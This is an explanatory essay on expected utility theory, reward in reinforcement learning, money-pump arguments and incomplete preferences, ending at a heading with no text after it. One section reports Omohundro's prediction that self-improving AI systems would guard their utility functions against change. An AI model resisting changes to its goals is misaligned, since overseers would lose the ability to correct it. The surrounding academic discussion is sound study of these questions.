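# Why one utility function may not capture an agent's preferences, and what changing preferences mean for reinforcement learning

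## What a utility function is and how a reinforcement learning agent uses one

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options, given what it believes and prefers. In its orthodox form, expected utility theory, a single utility function represents the agent's preferences by assigning a number to every outcome, and the agent should pick the option with the highest expected number. Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, has a similar structure. A program receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to maximize the total reward. Both fields start from the assumption that one scale of numbers can represent everything an agent is after. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have questioned this because people seem unable to rank some pairs of options, because their rankings depend on circumstances, and because what they want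 changes over a lifetime.

### The four axioms

Expected utility theory starts from comparisons between options. Decision theorists write A ≿ B when the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A. If both hold, the agent ranks A and B equally and is indifferent between them, written A ~ B. Together, these comparisons make up the agent's preference relation. The options include lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B may themselves be lotteries.

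In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preference relations over lotteries amount to maximising expected utility. They needed four axioms, two of which concern ranking as such:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone is indifferent if, for example, they would be equally satisfied with an apple and a banana (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2023). Completeness rules out having no view on how two options compare. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Steele and Stefánsson question whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more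 people reaching the age of sixty. Whether an agent's preferences must be complete depends largely on what "preference" means. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, they will be complete, since the agent will have to choose something. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better, the agent may not have made one.

Transitivity rules out cyclical preferences. The usual argument for it is that an agent with such preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own ranking.

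The other two axioms concern chance:

- Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some p from 0 to 1 for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Two coins with the same bias can illustrate the independence axiom. Tails on either coin wins chocolate, while heads wins an apple on one coin and a banana on the other. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the bias. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by supposing that the coin has already landed but is hidden. If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, the choice is only between the two fruits.

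The continuity axiom guarantees a break-even point. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, and that preference would violate the axiom. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a very small chance of being killed by a car.

### Building a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u for which

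A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where the expected utility EU of a lottery is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. The usual proof constructs the function, and three outcomes are enough to show how.

Steele and Stefánsson use three holidays. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Give the best outcome, Cardiff, a utility of 1, and the worst, Amsterdam, a utility of 0. Now offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the two are exactly level. By continuity such a point exists. If it comes when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then

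u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

With that number, we can work out choices that the ranking of the three cities leaves open. An even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff has an expected utility of 0.875, while an 80% chance of Cardiff with a 20% chance of Amsterdam has 0.8, so a traveller who satisfies the axioms prefers the first lottery. The same method works with more outcomes, using the break-even probability of each against the best and the worst.

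The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam had a utility of 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have 4, three quarters of the way up, and the two lotteries would have expected utilities of 4.5 and 4.2, in the same order as before. The new function is u′ = 4u + 1. In general, multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change any comparison of expected utilities, and any two functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries are related in this way. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but the larger of two temperature gaps is the same on both scales.

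A utility of 0.75 therefore has no meaning by itself, and no one can compare it with another person's 0.75. Two travellers might share all the preferences above even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Likewise, the axioms provide no common scale for one person's utilities before and after a change of preferences, which matters for any proposal to add those utilities together.

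### States, rewards and returns

Picking a holiday is a single decision, but a reinforcement learning agent makes many in a row, and each affects which situations it meets later. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), sets out the usual model. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and then receives a reward and moves to a new state. In one example, a robot collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low, and its actions are to search, wait or recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

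The model is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a condition on how the designer describes the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. A history, or trajectory, is the full sequence of observations and actions up to some point. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A policy may depend on the whole history, but in an MDP with ordinary rewards the agent loses nothing by looking only at the present state.

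What the agent maximises is the expected value of the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. At γ = 0 the agent maximizes only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it gives later rewards more weight. Discounting can also keep the total reward finite in a task that never ends. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step would add up to infinity, but with γ below 1 the total is 1/(1 − γ).

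Take γ = 0.5 and the five rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, figures from one of the chapter's exercises. The return is

−1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.0625 × 2 = 2,

against an undiscounted sum of 12. One can also work backwards, since the return at any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after. From the last reward to the first, the returns are 2, 4, 8, 6 and again 2.

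### The Bellman equation

The backward calculation is the basis of most methods in the field. Let V(s) be the value of state s, meaning the highest expected return the agent can achieve from there. Then

V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ],

where p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r, and the sum runs over all the possible next states and rewards. This is the Bellman equation for optimal values, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from its best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

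There is one such equation for each state, so n states give n equations in n unknowns. Once the agent has the solution, it can compare its actions by looking only one step ahead. The action that looks best one step ahead is also best in the long run, because the values of the next states already account for the rest of the future.

Another of the chapter's exercises illustrates both the equation and the effect of the discount factor. From a home state, the agent can go left, which gives a reward of 1 on the way out and 0 on the way back, or right, which gives 0 on the way out and 2 on the way back. Always going left has a value of 1/(1 − γ²), and always going right has a value of 2γ/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, these values are about 5.3 and 9.5, so the agent should go right. With γ = 0 it should go left, and with γ = 0.5 the two choices are equally good. The best choice depends on the discount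 factor even though the rewards stay the same, so the discount factor is part of how the agent's goal is specified.

An agent can rarely solve the equation exactly, because it would need to know the transition probabilities and have enough computing power. Sutton and Barto estimate that solving it for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, would have taken the fastest computers of their day thousands of years. Working systems approximate the values instead.

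### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. Sutton and Barto support it with examples: a walking robot that earns reward in proportion to its forward motion, a maze runner that loses 1 for every step before it escapes, and a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. These examples are good evidence that reward maximisation is widely useful, but weak evidence for a claim about all goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that researchers in the field should relax.

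The hypothesis is narrower than expected utility theory. An agent that maximises expected return has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, in which the utility of each whole history is its return. But a utility function over histories cannot always be split into a reward for each step that doesn't depend on earlier steps. Several theorems from the 2020s give the exact conditions under which it can.

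### Utility and reward

A utility function summarises preferences that an agent already has, and it is one of many equivalent ways to write them down. Reward is a signal that a learning system receives during training, and it helps produce the system's eventual behaviour. Both are numbers that an agent may be said to maximise, and writers often treat them as the same thing.

Adding a constant to every outcome's utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best, because the agent collects the constant at each step and so collects more of it over a longer history. If the designer of the maze task adds 2 to each step's reward, raising it from -1 to 1, the runner's best policy is never to leave the maze.

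In most applications, the preferences that matter are the designer's, and the reward is meant to convey them but can fail to. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Such a reward would not rank winning highest, as the designer's utility function would. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude more generally that a reward of "7" means nothing until someone specifies which preferences the numbers stand for.

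What a trained agent values may also differ from what it was rewarded for. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that in deep reinforcement learning, where the agent is a large neural network, reward is best understood by its mechanical effect on the network. For example, reward for picking up trash strengthens the computations that led the network to recognise trash and go after it. Turner concludes that the trained agent will not come to value the reward signal itself as its main goal. If that is right, we cannot infer a trained agent's preferences from its reward function, and we need experiments to find out whether it has coherent preferences at all.

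### Gaps, conditions and changes

Three separate difficulties for the single utility function often go under one heading. They need different remedies.

Preferences can have gaps. A school leaver may prefer neither medicine to music nor music to medicine, yet not consider the two careers equally good. A single utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Many gaps are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of a person choosing among five objects who knows which she likes best and doesn't need to rank the other four. Some gaps come only from a lack of knowledge or reflection.

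Other preferences are conditional. For example, a walker may prefer to have an umbrella only if it rains. This ranking is complete and does not change, and a utility function can easily represent it if the outcomes include the weather. A preference may also depend on the past, as when someone who had soup for lunch wants anything but soup for dinner. The outcomes then have to include the relevant part of the history, and a reward that depends only on the latest step may not be enough.

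Finally, preferences change. A woman who loved loud concerts at twenty may prefer quiet evenings at fifty. A different utility function might describe her well at each age, but it is unclear which of the two should govern a choice that affects both. A change of belief can look like a change of preference, but a walker who leaves the umbrella at home after hearing a better forecast still ranks every combination of umbrella and weather as before. According to Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in *Preference Change*, most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do, although preferences can also change when unforeseen possibilities come to light or without any measurable change in belief. Strohmaier and Messerli, in a separate work also titled *Preference Change*, ask whether decision theory can accommodate such changes.

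A change in preferences can be rewritten as one constant preference with a condition, such as preferring concerts when young and quiet when old, only if the person held that whole preference from the start. For the woman, this means that at twenty she already wanted quiet evenings in old age. If at twenty she wanted to still be going to concerts at fifty, then her earlier and later rankings of the same evenings conflict, and describing the outcomes more fully will not remove the conflict.

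## The case that a rational agent has one utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent that satisfies the four axioms has a utility function, but not that a rational agent must satisfy them. The main argument that rationality requires the axioms is that an agent that violates them will, in some situations, end up worse off by its own ranking than it had to be, even if it knows in advance every choice it will face. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes this argument for each axiom in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

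### Paying to go in a circle

In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, a dean offers a new recruit a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige costs him only $500. But he prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract:

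1. The recruit swaps A for C and has paid $20.
2. He swaps C for B and has paid $40.
3. He swaps B for A and has paid $60.

He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same trades again. No utility function fits his preferences, since A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The size of the fee doesn't matter, because anyone who strictly prefers one option to another should be willing to pay at least a little for it.

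A recruit who knows about all three offers can avoid the loss. He can predict that once he holds B he will pay to get A back, so accepting B would leave him with A and $60 less. He prefers to stop at C, having paid $20 for a contract he likes better than A.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean now starts by asking for $20 to end the discussion and leave the recruit with A. If the recruit refuses, the dean will offer him B for free, then C if he turns down B. If he turns down both, he keeps A. The recruit reasons backwards from the last offer. He would take C over A, so turning down B means getting C. He prefers B to C, so refusing to pay means getting B. He prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, so he pays. His foresight leads him to pay for A, which he could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. If small changes in money don't affect his preferences, a longer series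 of such offers can cost him over $1,000,000.

Few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson assumes that this makes no difference, because a combination of preferences is irrational if it would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation. This assumption doesn't imply that an agent with cyclic preferences will actually lose money.

### Abandoning a plan after a coin toss

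The argument for independence involves a chance event. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, adapts a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Anyone with both preferences has no utility function. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

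u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million),

and the second requires

0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million).

Doubling both sides of the second line gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first.

The 45% and 50% lotteries are the original pair with a coin toss added first. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets either the sure million or the 90% chance of $5 million. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects the prize for tails and starts on the sure million. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch, because a 45% chance of $5 million looks better than a 50% chance of $1 million. The coin lands tails. The player now prefers a certain million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. The switch is where it started, and the player is two cents poorer.

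A player with foresight wouldn't pay the first penny, knowing that the change wouldn't last. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson gives a version that works even on a player with foresight. In terms of the same lotteries, suppose the switch starts on the $5 million side, and the player knows that after tails there will be a free chance to move it. The player expects to take that chance, so leaving the offer in place amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million. Since the player prefers a 45% chance of $5 million, it seems worth paying a small fee in advance to cancel the offer. But the player could have had the same lottery without the fee by turning the offer down, so the fee is wasted whichever way the coin lands.

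Gustafsson builds a related scheme against preferences that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black, but prefer a bet that pays $100 on black or yellow to one that pays $100 on red or yellow. The second pair of bets only adds the same prize for yellow to each of the first pair, so reversing the preference violates independence.

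### How far the arguments go

Gustafsson claims to have a compelling money-pump argument for each of completeness, transitivity and independence. Each argument relies on further premises, some of which are easier to dispute than they seem in the examples.

Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Someone who cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. Gustafsson turns such preferences into a cycle by adding small charges. Suppose the second and third lumps cost a cent each. The drinker now prefers one lump to two and two to three, to save a cent, but still prefers three to one for the taste. This argument assumes that a cent is enough to break any indifference, and that assumption is itself a special case of transitivity. But someone indifferent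 between free trips to Austin and Boston might remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar.

To avoid assuming what he wants to prove, Gustafsson offers an alternative with three lotteries, which assign the three options in rotated order to three possible events. In every event, each lottery gives an option at least as good as the next lottery does (the first follows the third), and in one event it gives a better one. If the agent prefers a lottery that is never worse and sometimes better, its strict preferences among the three lotteries form a cycle.

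The coin-toss argument rules out preferring A to B while preferring the lottery with B to the matching lottery with A, but it still allows an agent to prefer A to B and be indifferent between the two lotteries. To exclude this indifference, Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity, and a principle that making a prize slightly worse makes the lottery worse.

For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". Suppose someone would accept no risk of sudden death, however small, to get a second candy bar. If they already have two bars and a tiny risk of death, they will pay the same price to remove that risk whether it is one in a million or one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore collect that price in return for almost nothing. But the buyer does get a slightly lower chance of dying, which they want. Gustafsson concedes that a rule against such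 purchases may be less plausible than a rule against paying for what one could keep for free.

Some critics object that money pumps can also exploit agents with a utility function. Suppose an exploiter offers an endless series of trades, each adding to the agent's money, but takes it all back, plus a fee, if the agent never stops. Accepting each trade looks better than stopping, so even an expected utility maximiser seems bound to lose. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require an agent with foresight to accept every trade, because accepting the first would then lead to a loss. The agent still has to stop at some point and forgo a sure gain. He concludes that forgoing a sure gain is not a sign of irrationality, but paying for what one could have kept for free is.

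### From rational agents to capable AI systems

Even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires, an agent might keep violating the requirement. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems able to improve themselves would come to satisfy it, by converging on the kind of design that von Neumann's work describes. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he counts a system as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit according to its own values. A system that can examine and rewrite itself has a reason to remove whatever causes such losses. Omohundro (2008) therefore expects self-improving systems to represent their goals as utility functions and to guard those functions against change, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies.

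Yudkowsky asks whether an agent follows a dominated strategy, one that does strictly worse than some alternative, so his version doesn't need an exploiter. His example is a hospital administrator with a limited budget who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one life but refuses $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three, reversing those decisions would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spare. Apart from complications such as projects too large for the budget, the administrator can avoid such waste only by acting as if a life had a consistent price, whether or not they have one in mind.

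Yudkowsky concludes from such examples that if we cannot see an advanced AI wasting resources in these ways, it will look to us as though it has probabilities and a utility function, at least approximately. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an essay on the website Arbital, describes how an AI might come to avoid such waste. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose could spend $150 on three taxi rides and end up where it began. The agent might notice the waste and change itself, its programmers might fix it, or training might reinforce cheaper behaviour. None of these corrections requires knowledge of decision theory, because the lost money is enough to show that something is wrong.

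The article claims less than its title suggests. Because perfect coherence would take too much computation, it predicts only that humans won't be able to foresee any specific incoherence that leaves an advanced agent worse off. It accepts that harmless incoherence might persist, and that developers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers, without the optimisation that removes incoherence. It also advises against any approach to AI safety that would fail if an advanced agent turned out to be incoherent.

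Even if optimisation works as Arbital describes, it also supports the axioms less than Gustafsson's argument does. Gustafsson condemns preferences that would lead to a loss in even one possible situation, whereas training and self-correction can respond only to losses that occur or that someone foresees. An agent that never meets the taxi loop has no need to change the preferences that would trap it there. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes the result as a force towards coherence that acts only on things with preferences that their own choices could frustrate. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that this force still matters for how AI systems will behave.

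The formal support is also weaker than writers on AI sometimes suggest. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a note that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and that mathematicians wouldn't call them proofs. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems that people usually cite, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and finds none stating that agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

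### A theorem about final states

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proves a small result that doesn't involve trades or exploiters. It considers a deterministic MDP that ends at a fixed time. The agent receives reward only for the final state, and its policy may depend on the time and the current state.

They show that some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value, in which case every policy is optimal. For example, suppose an agent can move between any of three rooms at every step, and its policy is to always stay put. If that policy is optimal, room 1 must be worth at least as much as rooms 2 and 3, because an agent that starts in room 1 could have ended in either of them. The same reasoning applies to an agent that starts in room 2 or room 3, so all three rooms must have the same value.

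The general proof works the same way. Suppose that, at a given time, the policy moves from one state to X when it could have moved to Y, and from another state to Y when it could have moved to X. If the policy is optimal, the final states it reaches from X and from Y must have equal value. Every such reversal adds an equation. If the equations link all the final states, the policy is optimal only if those states all have the same value. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some assignment of unequal values.

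The restriction to final states is essential because any policy could be optimal if earlier steps also had rewards. Wentworth and Lorell see the main lesson as being that coherence substantially constrains agents that act now to influence something later, but is trivially satisfied by agents that care only about each step as it comes. They also extend the result to nearly optimal policies, for which a reversal implies that two values are close rather than equal.

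The model has no randomness, so the theorem doesn't bear on independence or derive the agent's probabilities. The proof doesn't work if the agent is unsure which state it is in. The theorem also doesn't imply that staying put is a mistake, since an agent with no ranking of the rooms might reasonably stay. It gives no reason to expect that AI systems will care mainly about final states. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked for the missing argument that a superintelligence would belong to this restricted class of agents.

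### Whether an agent should look only ahead

Gustafsson's arguments against agents with foresight share a premise that he calls Decision-Tree Separability. The premise is that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach. The recruit therefore predicts that he would take C over A if the dean offered it, and the player predicts taking the sure million after tails, regardless of how they reached those points. Without this premise, the recruit could refuse every offer, the player could leave the switch alone, and neither would lose anything.

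The economist Peter Hammond defended the premise systematically in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). Suppose that in one problem, the player chooses before the coin toss between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. In another, the coin is tossed first, and if it lands tails, the player chooses between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. The player's possible plans lead to the same two lotteries in both problems, so if only consequences matter, the player should make the same choice in both. Hammond also requires that the player choose after tails exactly as if that choice were the whole problem. So anyone who would choose the sure $1 million over the 90% chance of $5 million must also prefer the 50% chance of $1 million to the 45% chance of $5 million, as independence requires. Hammond proved that these requirements, applied to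 all finite decision trees, yield a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Adding continuity gives expected utility.

If the past matters to someone, Hammond includes it in the description of the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million can then be a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. But with fine enough descriptions, any preferences can be made to satisfy the axioms. The recruit could insist that paying $20 for A when it was available for free is a different outcome from merely paying $20 for A, and that he likes it less than B. Gustafsson responds that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He accepts that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice, since it requires a judgement about what people may rationally care about.

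Mark Machina, also an economist, rejected the premise in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). In his example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This preference violates independence, which implies that an even chance of two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either. If the coin favours Abigail, Benjamin can argue that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. He is right if she considers only what happens next, and the losing child could make the same argument after every toss. She answers that Benjamin already had his chance in the first toss.

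Machina argues that a risk someone has already borne can still matter. An agent that cares about a lottery as a whole has no reason to ignore the branches that didn't happen, and requiring it to ignore them assumes a version of independence from the start. But such an agent's choices then depend on events it can no longer affect. Two people with the same tastes and options may have to choose differently because they faced different risks earlier, and someone who has forgotten those risks may not know what to choose. Fairness makes this easy to accept in the mother's case, but it is harder to see why a player who has just seen tails should turn down a certain million because the coin might have landed heads. The mother also stops being a counterexample if the outcome is "Abigail gets the treat after a fair draw", because her preferences then satisfy independence.

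The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another solution in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His "resolute" agent adopts the plan it ranks best at the outset and carries it out, even when it would choose differently without a plan. The player would settle on the 45% chance of $5 million, turn down the sure million after tails and pay no fees. McClennen defends this on practical grounds, since the resolute agent gets the lottery it wanted, while an agent that cannot trust itself has to pay to restrict its later choices.

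Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that every version of this has a fault. If the player still prefers the million after tails, refusing it means acting against an all-things-considered preference. If adopting the plan changes the player's preferences, the player has escaped by giving up the original ones, which is the change the money-pump argument was meant to support. If the plan removes the ability to deviate, the player has an option that the original problem didn't include. The player might also care about sticking to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson considers this irrational because the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply. A defender of McClennen can reply that the player has a reason to keep the plan because it is an advantage to be an agent that keeps plans. Gustafsson answers that this advantage gives the player no reason to keep the plan once a better option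 is available, but this restates the premise that McClennen rejects.

The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the premise for a related reason. It argues that an agent should choose on behalf of its counterparts in other possible branches as well as for itself, and that it can succeed in some decision problems only by doing so. This has the same drawback as Machina's reply, because the agent must sometimes accept a worse result in the branch it is actually in.

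Resoluteness helps agents that violate independence more than it helps agents with cyclic preferences. The player has a best plan to stick to, but the recruit has none, because he prefers another contract to whichever one he plans to end up with. The case for transitivity is therefore stronger than the case for independence, and this affects the prediction about AI. Training that penalises wasted resources could produce an agent that satisfies independence or one that violates it but keeps to its plans, since neither would pay to move the switch back and forth.

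## The case that some options cannot be ranked

Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. If an agent may leave two options unranked, those arguments don't apply to it, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't give it a utility function. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Karni and Vierø (2022) quote his remark in *Comparative Incompleteness* and give the choice between two medical treatments as an example.

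### The small-improvement test

A single choice doesn't show whether the person preferred the option they took, was indifferent, or had no ranking. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley distinguishes indifference from having no ranking by making one option slightly better.

Someone with no preference between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. This person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. If they were indifferent between the egg and the album, transitivity would require them to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. They don't, so either their preferences aren't transitive or they have a gap between the egg and the album, meaning they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent. A large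 enough improvement can still settle the choice, and most people would take the egg if it came with ten million dollars.

Indifference isn't always transitive, as with the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar. A defender of completeness might use this to explain the choice between the egg and the album, but the person choosing notices the dollar and wants it. A better reply is that the person does rank the two but hasn't yet worked out how. Similarly, a chess player who can't tell which of two moves is stronger won't let a dollar decide it, although one move may well be stronger. The test can't exclude this possibility. It shows at most that someone has no settled ranking now, and further thought might supply one in some cases but not in others.

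Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, consider incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life. They object that, under orthodox decision theory, people who have them are irrational and get no advice. Gaps in people's preferences are harder to find from their behaviour than the egg example suggests, because a researcher can't always add a dollar to one of the options. When researchers can't choose which sets of options people face, it is computationally hard to test whether the choices fit an incomplete preference, according to Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*

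### Several utility functions in place of one

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for agents that do not rank every pair of options. Such an agent can still have a utility function that gives a higher expected value to any lottery it strictly prefers. But a higher value does not imply a preference, since one of two unranked lotteries may also have the higher value. A single function of this kind therefore does not show which lotteries are unranked. Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. One of the conditions that would repair it is that a finite number of linear functions define the preference order.

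Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, keep the missing information by using a whole set of utility functions, U. For any lotteries p and q,

p ≿ q exactly when EUᵤ(p) ≥ EUᵤ(q) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ is the expected utility calculated with the function u. The agent strictly prefers p if, in addition, at least one function gives p a higher value. If one function favours p and another favours q, the agent has a gap. Dubra and colleagues proved that such a set exists if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness and the prizes form a compact metric space, a condition that any finite set of prizes meets.

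Two functions are enough for the school leaver who can't rank medicine and music. Suppose the first gives more weight to security and the second to creative work, and that both count money in favour of a career:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 2 |
| Medicine with a small bonus | 7 | 3 |
| Music | 2 | 6 |

Medicine with the bonus is better than plain medicine on both functions, so the school leaver prefers it. Medicine is better than music on the first function and worse on the second, so there is a gap between them, and the bonus is too small to close it. A bonus worth 5 on each function would close it, because medicine would then score 11 and 7, higher than music on both. Given all three options in the table, the school leaver may choose music or medicine with the bonus, but not plain medicine.

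A weighted average of the two functions would rank every option. With equal weights, medicine with the bonus scores 5 and music scores 4. If the first function has less than 3/8 of the weight, music scores higher. Each set of positive weights gives a completion, a complete ranking that keeps every preference the school leaver already has and fills in the rest. But those preferences give no reason to choose one set of weights over another. The set U isn't strictly unique either, because adding an average of two of its functions makes no difference. Whenever both functions agree on a comparison, their average agrees too. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique apart from changes like this, which leave the preferences the same.

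Preferences with gaps also raise a problem about gambles that complete preferences don't. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes holds an offer to study medicine and which holds an offer to study music. Someone then adds the small bonus to the left envelope, worth 1 on each function in either career. The left envelope now has an expected utility of 5 on both functions and the right envelope has 4, so the school leaver should prefer the left. Yet they know that if they looked inside, they would have no preference, however the coin had landed. The preference for the left envelope follows from Stochastic Dominance, roughly the principle that an agent should prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better prizes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines this principle alongside one that compares gambles state by state.

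### A committee that keeps its pizza

A set of utility functions doesn't determine how an agent chooses between unranked options. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* considers an agent that keeps what it has when offered an unranked alternative. The agent prefers pizza with pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and likes pizza with both toppings best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent agent would be willing to make either swap for free. Because this agent refuses both swaps, nobody can charge it for trading in a circle.

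A committee of two can reproduce these choices. One member has a utility of 1 if the pizza has pepperoni and 0 if it doesn't, and the other has the same utilities for mushroom. The committee accepts a swap only if at least one member gains and neither loses. Starting from plain cheese, it accepts whichever single topping is offered first. It then refuses to swap that topping for the other, because one member's utility would fall from 1 to 0. It would still accept a swap to a pizza with both toppings. When only single toppings are on offer, the final pizza depends on the order of the offers.

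Wentworth argued that a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided the preferences contain no cycles. The committee can have one member for each complete ranking that keeps the agent's existing preferences and fills in the gaps. All the members then agree wherever the agent has a preference, and they disagree about every pair the agent leaves unranked. This is the unanimity condition of Dubra and colleagues, applied to definite outcomes and combined with a rule that the agent keeps its current option when the members disagree.

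*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains that the essay grew out of a question about what utility function the world's financial markets have. Wentworth answered that a market of utility-maximising traders cannot be exploited but may have no utility function of its own. Each trader can refuse a trade, so the market acts like a committee whose members have vetoes. However, the committee is only a way of describing choices, and it is weak evidence that an agent's mind consists of separate parts if its choices fit the description. The description also does not determine which of the two toppings the agent picks when it has no pizza yet and must choose one.

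### The money pump for completeness

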